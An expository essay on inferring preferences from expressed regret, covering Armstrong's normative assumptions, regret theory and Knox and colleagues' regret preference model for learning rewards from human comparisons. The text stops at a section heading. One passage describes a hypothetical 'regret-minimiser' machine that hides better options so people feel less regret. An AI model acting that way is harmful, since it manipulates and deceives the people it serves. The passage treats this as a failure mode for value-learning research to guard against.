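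Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call and compare hands. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob's love and think that losing to him will put him in a good mood. In this hand, the reward function for love is the negative of the reward function for money.

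| | Thinks her hand is better | Thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob | Fold | Call |

She calls either because she wants money and trusts the odds, or because she wants Bob and trusts his confidence. Suppose an observer can read her decision procedure. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below one half. The action is the same, but the first procedure looks like an attempt to win and the second like an attempt to lose.

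Normally we would expect to learn what Alice wants by watching her for longer. If she saw two tens in Bob's hand, she would fold if she wanted money and call if she wanted Bob. *Figuring out what Alice wants* concedes this, but attributes it to assumptions that people share about each other. In principle, an Alice who wants Bob could behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We rule her out because no human we know of works like that. Asking her isn't a reliable test either, since people have strong motives to lie about both poker and desire.

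An observer who reads the procedure also has to work out what its parts mean, which is difficult. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers what would justify the label. A number derived from Bob's manner is more plausibly an estimate of who will win if it moves in the right direction whenever he reveals his cards. A harder case is the game Codenames, in which Alice must guess which word Bob is hinting at. Her model of his associations is wrong and gets worse with every round, which could suggest that she is trying to lose. But if that model is part of a larger one that is active whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

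In one sense this escapes the impossibility result, because the theorem concerns policies, and the inside of the agent is additional evidence. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the post's author proposes looking for the internal models in which people label actions and outcomes as better or worse, and treating those labels as the basis of preferences. He accepts that treating them this way is a normative assumption. A commenter replies that the observer would also have to decide which labels belong to the person. Someone who imagines what a friend wants has a small model of that friend's likes and dislikes in her head, and an observer reading her brain would need a rule for excluding those.

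## Theory: treating expressed regret as evidence about reward

To get past the impossibility result, an observer has to add an assumption that behaviour can't supply, and regret may provide one. In *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Armstrong notes that people constantly judge each other's rationality and often agree. Almost everyone considers anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, a bias rather than a value. These judgements also seem to help people predict one another. Since behaviour alone can't explain the agreement, people must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong suggests that one of them is that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about what a person wants.

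### What kind of assumption this is

Two explanations could account for the lottery player's behavior. In one, she cares only about money, buys tickets on impulse and afterwards honestly admits that she was wrong. In the other, she enjoys tickets and says she was wrong because people expect it of her. Both explanations predict the same purchase and the same remark, so if each had a probability of 0.5 before she spoke, each still does afterwards.

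An observer who trusts regret can then make an extra update, for example by multiplying the odds of the honest explanation by 4, which raises its probability to 0.8. Or he can build the assumption into his prior and start at 0.8, in which case the purchase and the remark don't change the probability. Armstrong points out that the two methods are equivalent, though one may be practical to compute when the other is not. The prior has to cover every candidate pair in advance, including everything the person would say in every situation, whereas the observer can wait until she says something before making an update.

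Armstrong goes further and treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as aids to discovering one that already exists. In his view, the assumption "stated regret is accurate" is therefore neither correct nor incorrect in itself, and we have to judge whether it is a good definition of human reward.

A commenter on the post objects that this seems to presuppose moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think or feel. The commenter doesn't necessarily reject Armstrong's method, but thinks a realist could explain it equally well by saying that there is a fact about what is good for the lottery player and that her regret is a fallible sign of it. White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, mentions a case that would suit this realist. Huckleberry Finn, who grew up among slave-owners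 and absorbed their morality, could deeply regret doing what was in fact right. A realist can say that Huck's regret is mistaken, while someone who had made regret part of the definition could only complain that the definition gives an ugly result.

The objection does identify a gap in the argument, because a claim that behavioural evidence can't test isn't necessarily a matter of definition. But the dispute doesn't affect the calculations, since realists and anti-realists would multiply the odds by the same factor.

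### The sword and the phone

Armstrong illustrates the assumption with a small model. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". With the notation changed a little, her reward function is

α·S + β·H + γ·S·H + δ·(1 − S)·H.

Here S is 1 if she has the sword and 0 if she has the phone, and H is 1 if she says that she is happy and 0 if she says that she is unhappy. The constants can be negative, and they have these meanings:

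- α is how much more she values the sword than the phone.
- β is how much more she values saying that she is happy than saying that she is unhappy, whatever the gift.
- γ is the further value of saying that she is happy if she has the sword.
- δ is the further value of saying that she is happy if she has the phone.

The model treats the two sentences purely as actions, with no built-in meaning. The four possible totals are as follows.

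| | Says "happy" | Says "unhappy" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the sword | α + β + γ | α |
| Has the phone | β + δ | 0 |

Armstrong allows only two planners. The rational planner, p, picks the action with the highest reward, and the anti-rational planner, −p, picks the action with the lowest. Suppose she says "happy" when she gets the sword and "unhappy" when she gets the phone. If she is rational, then:

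- With the sword, α + β + γ ≥ α, so γ ≥ −β.
- With the phone, 0 ≥ β + δ, so −β ≥ δ.

Together these give γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. If she is anti-rational, both inequalities reverse, giving γ ≤ −β ≤ δ. A commenter asked whether the result needed more information about the reward terms, and Armstrong replied that he had taken them as normalised, so the constants alone determine their weights.

The constant α cancels because she already has her gift when she speaks. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with any α, so it doesn't show which gift she prefers. Under the regret assumption, what she says about her gifts is accurate, so she prefers the sword and α ≥ 0. The assumption doesn't determine which planner she has, as we can see by listing the four kinds of person who would say these things.

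| | Prefers the sword | Prefers the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wants to tell the truth and does | Wants to lie and does |
| Anti-rational | Wants to lie but tells the truth | Wants to tell the truth but lies |

The assumption removes the right-hand column, so it blocks the sign flip from the previous section, which would turn the truthful woman who wants the sword into an anti-rational woman who wants the phone. But it doesn't rule out an anti-rational woman who wants the sword, tries to hide it and fails. For example, let α = 10 and β = 0. If γ = 2 and δ = −2, she gains 2 by telling the truth instead of lying. If γ = −2 and δ = 2, she loses 2 by telling the truth, but her planner makes her tell it anyway. We can't tell from her words which woman she is, because speaking is an action that the planner chooses.

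This ambiguity wouldn't matter to somebody buying her next present, since the sword is the right gift on both readings. It also matters less for finding mistakes than it might seem, because the formula for computed regret, Reg(π, R), contains the policy and the reward function but not the planner. An observer who knows what she wants from the gifts can work out which of her actions lost her a better one, even if he doesn't know why she acted that way.

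However, this woman could not have made a mistake about the gift, because chance assigned it. When she says she is unhappy with the phone, she is dissatisfied with an outcome. Zeelenberg and colleagues would call this disappointment, since no other choice of hers would have brought her the sword. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), separates regret about an outcome from regret about an action. People who regret something generally see themselves as wanting the opposite. When they regret their own action and not just the outcome, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?", they also come to see themselves as partly irrational.

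### Adding a choice

Armstrong suggests letting the person affect the odds. Suppose she first pulls one of two levers, knowing that the left gives her the sword with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.2. If α = 10 and we ignore the small rewards from speaking, the left lever is worth 8 to her and the right lever 2, so the decision regret of pulling the right lever is 6.

An observer can now tell from her remarks about the gift which lever she should have pulled, but, as with the lottery ticket, the outcome doesn't prove whether she made a good choice. The observer has to combine what she says about the gift with what she did before she got it.

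With two decisions to explain, there are more planners to consider, because she might be rational about levers and anti-rational about speaking, or the other way round. If she prefers the sword and her remarks match that preference, these combinations fit:

- *She pulls the left lever.* Either she is rational throughout, or she is rational about levers but fails when she tries to lie.
- *She pulls the right lever.* Either she is anti-rational throughout, or she is honest and chose the wrong lever.

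A preference for simple explanations helps here, although it didn't in the previous section, because a planner that switches between maximising and minimising takes longer to describe than one that does the same thing throughout. If describing the switch takes 10 bits, the planner that doesn't switch is about 1,000 times as probable, by the same rule as before. A woman who pulls the left lever is then almost certainly rational.

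If a woman pulls the right lever, the same reasoning would lead the observer to conclude that she also tried to lie and failed, because the simplest planner is anti-rational throughout. Most of us would say that she is honest and made a mistake. A single trial isn't enough to identify a partly irrational agent.

Repeated trials can fix this. Suppose she makes 99 more choices, involving wheels, doors and cards, and picks the option that favours the sword every time. A planner that always minimises no longer fits her choices. The shortest planner that does fit is rational in all her choices and in what she says, except at the lever. The observer can now infer that she wants the sword, usually acts sensibly to get it and made a mistake with the lever.

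The inference depends on the normative assumption that her remarks about the gifts are always accurate. It also requires that she understood the levers, unlike the lottery player who was misled by a misprint.

Her remarks also give the sign of α but not its size. Suppose the left lever is so stiff that the effort of pulling it lowers her reward by 7. Pulling the right lever is then the better choice, because the left lever's extra chance of a sword is worth only 6. She would still be unhappy with the phone, so to show that she had made a mistake, she would have to comment on the choice as a whole.

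### "I knew it was wrong when I did it"

The lottery player's remark is about the choice as a whole. If we stop assuming that regret is always accurate, we can treat the remark as uncertain evidence and apply Bayes' rule. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Call a choice a mistake if another option was better by the chooser's own reward function, given what she knew. Suppose that mistakes and sound choices are equally likely beforehand. She makes the remark with probability 0.6 if the choice was a mistake and 0.1 if it wasn't. Then

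P(mistake | remark) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 6/7, or about 0.86.

The remark multiplies the odds of a mistake by 0.6/0.1 = 6. It is weaker evidence if something other than a mistake can prompt it. Suppose that after a bad outcome, people who chose well make the remark with probability 0.4, while people who chose badly still make it with probability 0.6. The remark then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A commenter on Armstrong's first post imagines an extreme case, a "hyperregret disorder" in which someone regrets every choice, so their regret is no evidence about their preferences.

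| | Remark after a mistake | Remark after a sound choice | P(mistake) if she makes the remark | P(mistake) if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| After a bad outcome | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Regrets everything | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Never happens |

The absence of expressed regret is also evidence, as the last column shows. Lottery purchases are a poor source of evidence from regret because 999 in 1,000 buyers lose, so the observer will nearly always see cases from the second row. A winner who said she had known that buying the ticket was wrong would be more convincing than a loser who said the same.

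The probability of a mistake also depends on the prior. If only one in ten of a woman's choices is a mistake, the remark in the basic case raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.40, so she still probably chose well. Hearing the remark again doesn't justify multiplying the odds by 6 a second time unless she had a new reason for it.

We can't estimate the figures 0.6 and 0.1 from people's choices and remarks alone. We would also need a set of choices that we already knew to be mistakes. If we swapped the two figures, the same remark would lower the probability of a mistake to 1/7. The normative assumption is now that people make such remarks more often after mistakes than after sound choices. This is much weaker than the claim that regret is always accurate, and easier to believe.

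### Regret after a sound choice

People can regret a sound choice for reasons other than bad luck. White discusses the philosopher Carla Bagnoli's claim that regret involves valuing an option one did not choose. In Bagnoli's example, Jackie has to choose between careers in modern dance and architecture, which she finds equally appealing and has equal talent for. She will feel some regret whichever she picks, even if she still endorses her decision. If she picks dance, her regret is good evidence that she values architecture but no evidence that she should have become an architect.

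So regret can be evidence about a person's reward function without being evidence of a mistake. In the Bayesian example, people like Jackie raise the chance of regret after a sound choice, while people who don't regret their mistakes lower the chance of regret after a mistake. White's example of the second kind is someone who eats an extra cookie while thinking it better not to, and then doesn't really regret it.

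People's regret about the same decision can also change with their circumstances. Someone who stays late at the office to finish an article may be glad she did when it wins her a fellowship, but regret it later when she finds she has grown apart from people she cares about. White thinks this variability may be a strength, because different things matter to us in different contexts. It is awkward for an observer, though, because the probability he assigns to her having made a mistake now depends on when he asks her. If her reward function hasn't changed and he wants to know whether the decision was a mistake given what she knew at the time, the answer shouldn't change either.

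White also distinguishes regret about acting out of character from regret about one's character. A man who wishes he were less ambitious may regret working through the weekend, even though doing so fit his ambition. Working was not a mistake under the reward function he had, but it was under the one he would like to have. An observer can't decide from his regret alone which reward function counts, and needs a further assumption.

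White is mainly interested in regret that surprises the person who feels it. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Mr. Stevens refuses to consider a relationship with the housekeeper, Miss Kenton, because of his ideas about how a butler should behave. Years later, when she admits that she has sometimes imagined sharing her life with him, his heart breaks. If somebody had asked him earlier what he wanted, he might have given a sincere but wrong answer, so his regret provides evidence about his preferences that an interview could have missed. The example is weaker evidence of decision regret, because he seems not to have known at the time what he was giving up.

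### Politeness and sincerity

Armstrong himself thinks the regret assumption kind of works. When a person makes a remark that seems to be about a gift, its meaning depends on whether she is speaking in private, whether she is talking to a fond but formal relative who just gave it to her, and whether she is really talking about the gift at all.

In the sword model, a large β represents politeness. Suppose β rises from 0 to 5, while α = 10, γ = 2 and δ = −2 as before. After getting the phone, she now gains 5 − 2 = 3 by saying she is happy, so she says it whichever gift she gets. She wants the sword as much as ever, but an observer who took both statements at face value might think she didn't mind which gift she got.

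The obvious fix is to trust regret only in suitable contexts, but the list of those contexts could be long and complicated. This undermines the earlier argument from simplicity, which relied on "her statements are always accurate" being a short rule. If the observer can add exceptions at will, he can explain away any remark, and he again faces the problem of telling biases from values. Armstrong concludes that assuming regret is often correct still helps somewhat, but that getting the most from this assumption would require a much better understanding of regret.

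One way to get that understanding is to ask people whether regret that they or others expressed was likely to be genuine. If we assume that their answers are correct, we can learn in which contexts to trust regret. But in the follow-up post, Armstrong points out that these answers can be unreliable too. A woman who falsely praises the phone she was given, out of politeness, will probably also insist that she meant it, so her second answer adds almost nothing to her first. If one group of people labels the remarks of another, the labels contain the first group's biases.

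Honest people aren't fully reliable judges of themselves either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and a 2015 study of the "bias blind spot", people's difficulty in seeing their own biases. Other people can't simply correct for this, because their standards differ too. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

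Armstrong mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, but he doesn't develop the idea in these posts. He mainly proposes that people first decide which emotions and stories about themselves matter, then train a machine to recognise these, and only then let it interpret large numbers of answers. He admits that the training labels would still be human answers, but he thinks some ways of using human answers work better than others.

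The proposal rests on an account of how we recognise biases. Armstrong argues that we judge rationality largely by deciding what shouldn't make a difference. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want something different. He then imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment, in which people pay more or less for the same product. In the first, they have heard a random number. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted them. In the third, the seller has also complimented or insulted them, and everyone knows that the exchange will be broadcast. Armstrong would call the effect a bias in the first version and perfectly rational in the third, with the second somewhere in between.

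We can't derive these judgements from behaviour alone. A commenter on the follow-up post notes that someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring might pay extra for it, like any other pleasure. Regret could help distinguish the cases, because someone who bought that pleasure should have no complaint afterwards, whereas most of us would be annoyed to learn that a random number had cost us money. The observer still has to assume that such annoyance reflects what people want, but no longer has to decide for them which influences are irrelevant.

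### The danger of a regret-minimiser

Armstrong warns that we need to balance the regret assumption against others, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser". He doesn't explain why, but a machine whose only evidence of people's losses is their regret can reduce the regret without reducing the losses. For example, it could give everyone the phone without telling them that a sword was available.

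The job offer in *Regret in Games* contains a version of this problem. Battigalli and colleagues include the agency making the offer as a second player. The agency can make Bob decide at once or give him more time, in which case he gets the best job available. Its payoff is 2 if he takes its job early, 1 if it gives him more time and 0 if he turns the job down. The chance that he could get a better job elsewhere is between 3/4 and 6/7.

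If Bob minds regret enough, he turns the job down only when he will later learn what he missed. The agency therefore gives him more time when he will learn this and rushes him when he won't. Keeping Bob uninformed gains the agency 1 and spares him the regret of finding out, so anyone who judged the agency by his regret would approve, even though he misses a better job more than three times in four.

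Computed regret could help check for manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine may be manipulating a person when it pushes him towards situations where his policy is far from the best one for his own reward function. Computing this regret requires an estimate of what the person wants that isn't based only on how much he complains.

### Agents who choose so as to avoid regret

Bob's fear of regret affects his choice before he has anything to regret, which makes it harder to infer what he wants from what he chooses. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) explores the idea that people seem to violate expected utility theory because money alone doesn't describe what they get. They may also care about learning that another option would have been better. Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983) adds that some people may pay a premium to avoid such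 regret. Although Bell calls this decision regret, he defines it by how the options turn out, so it is outcome regret in the sense used here.

In the version of regret theory that Loomes and Sugden published in 1982, the value of getting x when the other option would have given y is, with the symbols changed,

v(x) + g(v(x) − v(y)).

Here v is the value that x would have if the person had received it without choosing. The function g is negative when she did worse than she could have done, and may be positive when she did better. She chooses the option with the higher average total. We want to learn v, but her choices depend on both v and g.

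If g is a straight line, g(d) = kd, the difference between options A and B is (1 + 2k) times the difference in their average v, so k never changes which option she chooses. This is the linear-regret result from the first section. Battigalli and colleagues show that it does not hold in general beyond the classical setting, even with a single player. An observer can't learn k from these choices but doesn't need it to predict them. A helper deciding whether to tell her what she missed would still want to know k.

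If g is curved, taste and fear of regret are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman prefers a sure 75 to an 80% chance of 100, which is worth 80 on average. At least three explanations fit:

- *Taste.* Each extra unit of money is worth less to her than the last. If v is the square root of the amount, the sure sum is worth 8.66 and the gamble 8.
- *Fear of regret.* She values money linearly, but loses 0.01 times the square of any regret. The sure sum is worth 75 − 0.01 × 0.8 × 25² = 70, and the gamble is worth 80 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 75² = 68.75.
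- *Misjudged odds.* She values money linearly and feels no regret, but treats an 80% chance as 70%. The gamble then seems to be worth 70.

More choices can help to separate them. An observer could twice offer her a choice between a sure 25 and a 20% chance of 100. The first time, she knows she will hear the gamble's result whichever she chooses. The second time, she knows she won't hear it if she takes the sure 25. Suppose a woman who misjudges odds treats a 20% chance as 30%.

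| | Sure 75 or 80% chance of 100 | Sure 25 or 20% chance of 100 | The same, with no news of a rejected gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Sure sum | Sure sum | Sure sum |
| Fear of regret | Sure sum | Gamble | Sure sum |
| Misjudged odds | Sure sum | Gamble | Gamble |

The woman who fears regret chooses a gamble with a 20% chance of winning over a sure 25, because she would hate to turn it down and then hear that it would have won. Counting regret, the gamble is worth 15 to her and the sure 25 is worth 13.75. If she won't hear the result after turning the gamble down, she can take the 25 without regret, because she believes the gamble would have brought her 20 on average. An observer who saw only her choice to gamble might conclude that she enjoys gambling.

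*Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) tested the prediction that regret-averse people seek risk when the chance of a gain is low and avoid it when the chance is high. In the experiment, regret aversion predominated, but the predicted attitudes to risk did not appear. A taste for long shots is therefore a poor sign of regret aversion, and an observer who used the formula to subtract regret from people's choices could infer the wrong v.

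In *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, Bell responds to Paul Anand, who thought regret was probably widespread but worried that measurements of what people will give up to avoid it might also pick up disappointment. A woman who hates disappointment would also prefer a sure 75 to the gamble, because the sure 75 can't fall short of what she expected. The first column of the table therefore needs a fourth row for disappointment.

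Regret is also harder to use as evidence when people try to avoid it. They avoid options they expect to regret, or avoid finding out what they missed, so the observer hears less regret from them even when they have chosen badly. In the Bayesian example, the probability of the remark after a mistake falls below 0.6, and the remark is weaker evidence.

They may also be wrong about what they will regret. White discusses Emily, a doctoral student in an example by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who expects to regret an action and then doesn't, which suggests that she didn't value the alternative as she thought she did. Suppose that the woman who took the 20% gamble would, like Emily, have felt no regret on hearing that a gamble she had rejected had won. She gave up 5 on average to avoid a regret she would never have had. That was a mistake by her own reward function, but she is unlikely to express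 regret about it, because she never took the sure sum and so never found out that she wouldn't have minded.

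## Theory and human data: learning rewards from judgements of how well an agent decided

An observer who waits for people to express regret learns only about choices they made and results they know about. He could instead show someone two stretches of behaviour, not necessarily her own, and ask which she prefers. She doesn't have to feel anything about either one. AI developers already collect such comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program infers a reward function from the comparisons and an agent then learns to maximise it.

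To make the inference, the program needs a preference model, a formula for how likely someone with a given reward function is to prefer one stretch of behaviour to another. In the usual formula, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people tend to prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people tend to prefer the stretch that comes closer to optimal decisions. They call this the regret preference model. The regret in this model is computed regret, and the judge's answer takes the place of an expression of regret.

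### Reward collected and value lost

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for every move. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so someone who compares only reward has no reason to prefer either. Most people would presumably prefer the clip in which the van moves towards the destination.

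Knox and colleagues call such a clip a *segment*. To score one, write V*(s) for the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) for what it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. There are three scores to compare:

- *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the segment.
- *Deterministic regret* is V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)].
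- *Full regret* is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over every step in the segment.

The van starts at −5. After two moves in the right direction it is at −3, so its deterministic regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two moves in the wrong direction it is at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, which counts the two wasted moves and the two more it needs to get back.

If nothing is left to chance, full regret equals deterministic regret. Otherwise, they differ by the luck in each step, which is

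luck = [reward received + V*(next state)] − Q*(s, a).

This is how much better the outcome was than expected given the action, and it averages zero. Adding it to the deterministic regret of each step cancels the actual result and leaves V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which depends only on the situation and the action. Since Q* assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, this difference also excludes losses from later errors.

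The lottery ticket from the first section, which costs 2 and pays 1,000 one time in 1,000, shows the difference for a buyer who cares only about money.

| | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Luck | Full regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and wins | 998 | −998 | 999 | 1 |
| Buys and loses | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full regret is what we called decision regret. Deterministic regret differs slightly from outcome regret. It compares the result with the best the agent could have expected, rather than with the best option in hindsight, so the winner's score is negative.

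The model turns regret into a probability of preferring segment A to segment B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A)).

For the van, the regrets are 0 and 4, so people should prefer the right direction about 98% of the time. For the lottery, they should prefer not buying a ticket to buying a winning one about 73% of the time. If they compared partial returns instead, they would almost always choose the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training and the wording of the question affect which way they judge.

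### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if any reward function that best predicts an unlimited set of comparisons has the same optimal policies as the judge's own. They prove that the regret model has this property. The data must contain every possible pair of segments of a given length, infinitely many times, and the program must be free to consider every reward function. The proof then goes as follows:

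1. With unlimited data, the best-predicting reward function gives exactly the same probabilities as the judge's own. It therefore ranks all segments in the same order.
2. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. Since every segment is in the data, the top of the ranking contains every optimal action in every state.
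4. An optimal policy is any policy that takes only such actions. Two reward functions with the same top segments therefore have the same optimal policies.

The proof holds for any formula for the probabilities, as long as the judge prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time and chooses each segment equally often when the regrets are equal.

Partial return can fail this test. In one of Knox and colleagues' counterexamples, an agent chooses between a safe option with reward 0 and a gamble with equal chances of reward −10 or r_win. Suppose judges never make random errors. If r_win is 11, the gamble's average reward is 0.5, so it is the better choice. If r_win is 9, its average reward is −0.5, so the safe option is better.

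| | r_win = 11 | r_win = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Gamble | Safe option |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe option, loss | Win, safe option, loss |
| Ranking by full regret | Win and loss tied, then safe option | Safe option, then win and loss tied |

A judge who evaluates decisions by their results gives the same answers in both cases, so no amount of data from her would show which action is better. Deterministic regret has the same problem because it ranks these segments in the same order as partial return.

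Partial return can work here if the judge makes random errors, but only barely. Under the usual formula, a judge would prefer the safe option to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if r_win is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. The program would have to learn the value of the gamble from these rare errors, and it would have to be right about what causes them. Knox and colleagues regard this reliance on noise as undesirable.

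They also tested the problem in simulated grids, where a safe square gave a reward of 50 and risky squares gave 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, an average of 475. The program learned near-optimal behaviour in all ten grids from 3,000 comparisons based on regret, but in none from 3,000 based on partial return. Presumably it could infer from partial return that a win was better than the safe square, but not by how much.

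Partial return has another weakness, which doesn't involve chance. Adding the same number to the reward for every move raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change, but the best policy may. If each move gives the van a reward of −1, it should finish quickly, whereas if each move gives it +1, it should never arrive. Comparisons of equally long segments by partial return can't distinguish these cases, even if the judge makes random errors. If each segment contains only one action, the comparisons also can't show how much the judge discounts later rewards.

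Identifiability in this sense is weaker than an observer of preferences would like, because the proof shows only that the observer can recover what someone should do in one environment. Judges who always prefer lower regret would give the same answers whether r_win was 11 or 1,000, because the gamble is better in both cases. If the chance of winning then fell to 0.3, the gamble would be worth −3.7 with an r_win of 11 and 293 with an r_win of 1,000. The observer could infer the difference from how often the judges make errors, but would then again be relying on the formula for those errors.

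### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people, using a game in which a van drives around a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Either event ended the drive. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. The researchers taught people the rules and let them drive the van. They then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long, and asked which segment in each pair they preferred.

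The resulting dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers scored each model's predictions of these preferences by average log loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the answers people gave.

| Model | Loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Partial return and values of the start and end states, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

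A loss of 0.573 is like giving each answer a probability of about 0.56, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for guessing. The improvement over partial return is modest, as is partial return's improvement over guessing. No model could have reached a loss near zero, because people could also answer "same", and the loss on that answer is always at least 0.693. The researchers also compared pairs with the same difference in partial return and found that people's preferences still depended on how much the van's position had improved, which suggests that people consider more than the reward collected.

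The model with fitted weights shows where people departed from the regret formula. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the formula gives the value of the final position a weight of 1 and the value of the starting position a weight of −1. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53, so people gave the end of a drive almost the full weight but its start only about half.

Two flawless drives with the same costs, one from a square worth $45 and one from a square worth $40, both have zero regret, so the regret model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The fitted model predicts that about two people in three would prefer the drive from the $45 square. People may have been giving the driver credit for a fortunate start, or they may have found the value of the starting square hard to work out. Either way, an observer who treated their answers as pure judgements of decisions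 would be slightly wrong.

The study did not test whether people discount luck in what happens after a decision. Every move in the grid always had the same result, so a bad choice could never turn out well by luck. Full and deterministic regret were therefore always equal, and we can't tell from the data which one people use. The theoretical argument for full regret depends on the difference between the two, so the human data supports a weaker claim, that people consider where a drive leads as well as what it has earned so far.

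The choice of model also affected what a program could learn from the answers. Knox and colleagues collected the data in two stages. Using only the 1,437 preferences from the first stage, a program that assumed regret learned to drive almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. A program that assumed partial return scored −12.7 because it couldn't tell from those pairs whether an extra move was good or bad, which is the problem with adding a constant to every reward. The researchers had added the second stage specifically to help the partial return model, using pairs such as a drive that ended early and one that didn't. With all the data, both programs drove nearly optimally, but the one that assumed regret usually needed fewer comparisons.

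### From a rational chooser to a rational judge

The regret model avoids an assumption that caused trouble earlier, because it doesn't require the agent being judged to be rational, or even to want anything. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, the program learned from segments of random moves. It infers the judge's own reward function, using her judgements of the agent's behaviour as evidence.

Learning from judgements could be useful when someone makes bad decisions but can judge them well. The lottery player might buy a ticket on impulse at the counter but, at home, prefer a recording of herself walking past to one of herself buying. An observer who used her judgements would not mistake the impulse for a preference.

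But the model now depends on the judge being rational. Suppose we ask her whether buying a ticket or walking on was the better decision, under each of the first section's three explanations of her purchase. If she enjoys tickets, buying is better by 0.50, so the formula predicts that she will favour it 62% of the time. If she cares only about money and buys on impulse, walking on is better by 1, so she will favour buying 27% of the time. If she cares only about money but thinks the chance of winning is 1/400, she will again favour buying 62% of the time, because she makes the same error when judging as she did when buying.

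The observer can therefore recognise the impulse but can't tell whether she enjoys tickets or misjudges the odds. The regret model assumes that the judge knows the true odds, so if he applies it, he will conclude that she enjoys tickets. People make the same mistake when they infer preferences from choices, but here he is inferring them from her judgement of a choice. In this case he can easily correct the mistake by telling her the odds and asking again. Other errors, such as a habit of ignoring distant consequences, may be harder to correct in this way.

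Comparing two segments is also an action, so the impossibility result from the second section applies to judges as well as choosers. In a single choice, for example, a judge who wants to lose money but favours the decision that is worse for that goal gives the same answers as one who wants to make money and favours the better decision. Knox and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the judge favours lower regret. Because that assumption is normative, even unlimited comparisons can't confirm it.

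It may still be a better assumption than rational choice. People can often recognise a blunder that they would have made themselves, and a judge doesn't face the temptation that the agent faced. Knox and colleagues designed their grid so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find. The regret model still predicted people's answers better than partial return did, so it can be useful even when judges are imperfect.

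The study gives less reassurance that good judges are common. Of 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 who did poorly on questions about the game, then 35 more who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This was reasonable, because they had told everyone what each event was worth and needed to know who had understood. But an observer trying to infer someone's preferences can't discard answers that conflict with them, because the observer doesn't yet know what they are.

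For the same reason, the study shows only that people who had learned a scoring system applied it in a way that partly resembled the regret formula, not that people's judgements reveal their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues' measurements of rationality have the same limitation because they also relied on assigned goals.

Another objection, raised in *SP3O* (2026), is that the regret model assumes judges know, or can estimate, how much worse each action is than the best one. In a complicated task, this requires knowing what would follow from actions the agent didn't take. *SP3O*, which proposes a method for learning from comparisons without first learning a reward function, instead places its preference model between partial return and regret. Judges then consider what an action leads to but need less knowledge of how the environment works.

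In simulations on 100 grids, Knox and colleagues found that a program did worse when it assumed regret but the judges followed partial return than when it assumed partial return but the judges followed regret. The researchers don't consider this worrying, because people did not seem to judge by partial return. That is reasonable for the delivery grid, but we don't know how people would judge a drive that succeeded by luck.

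### Learning how bad an action is without learning why

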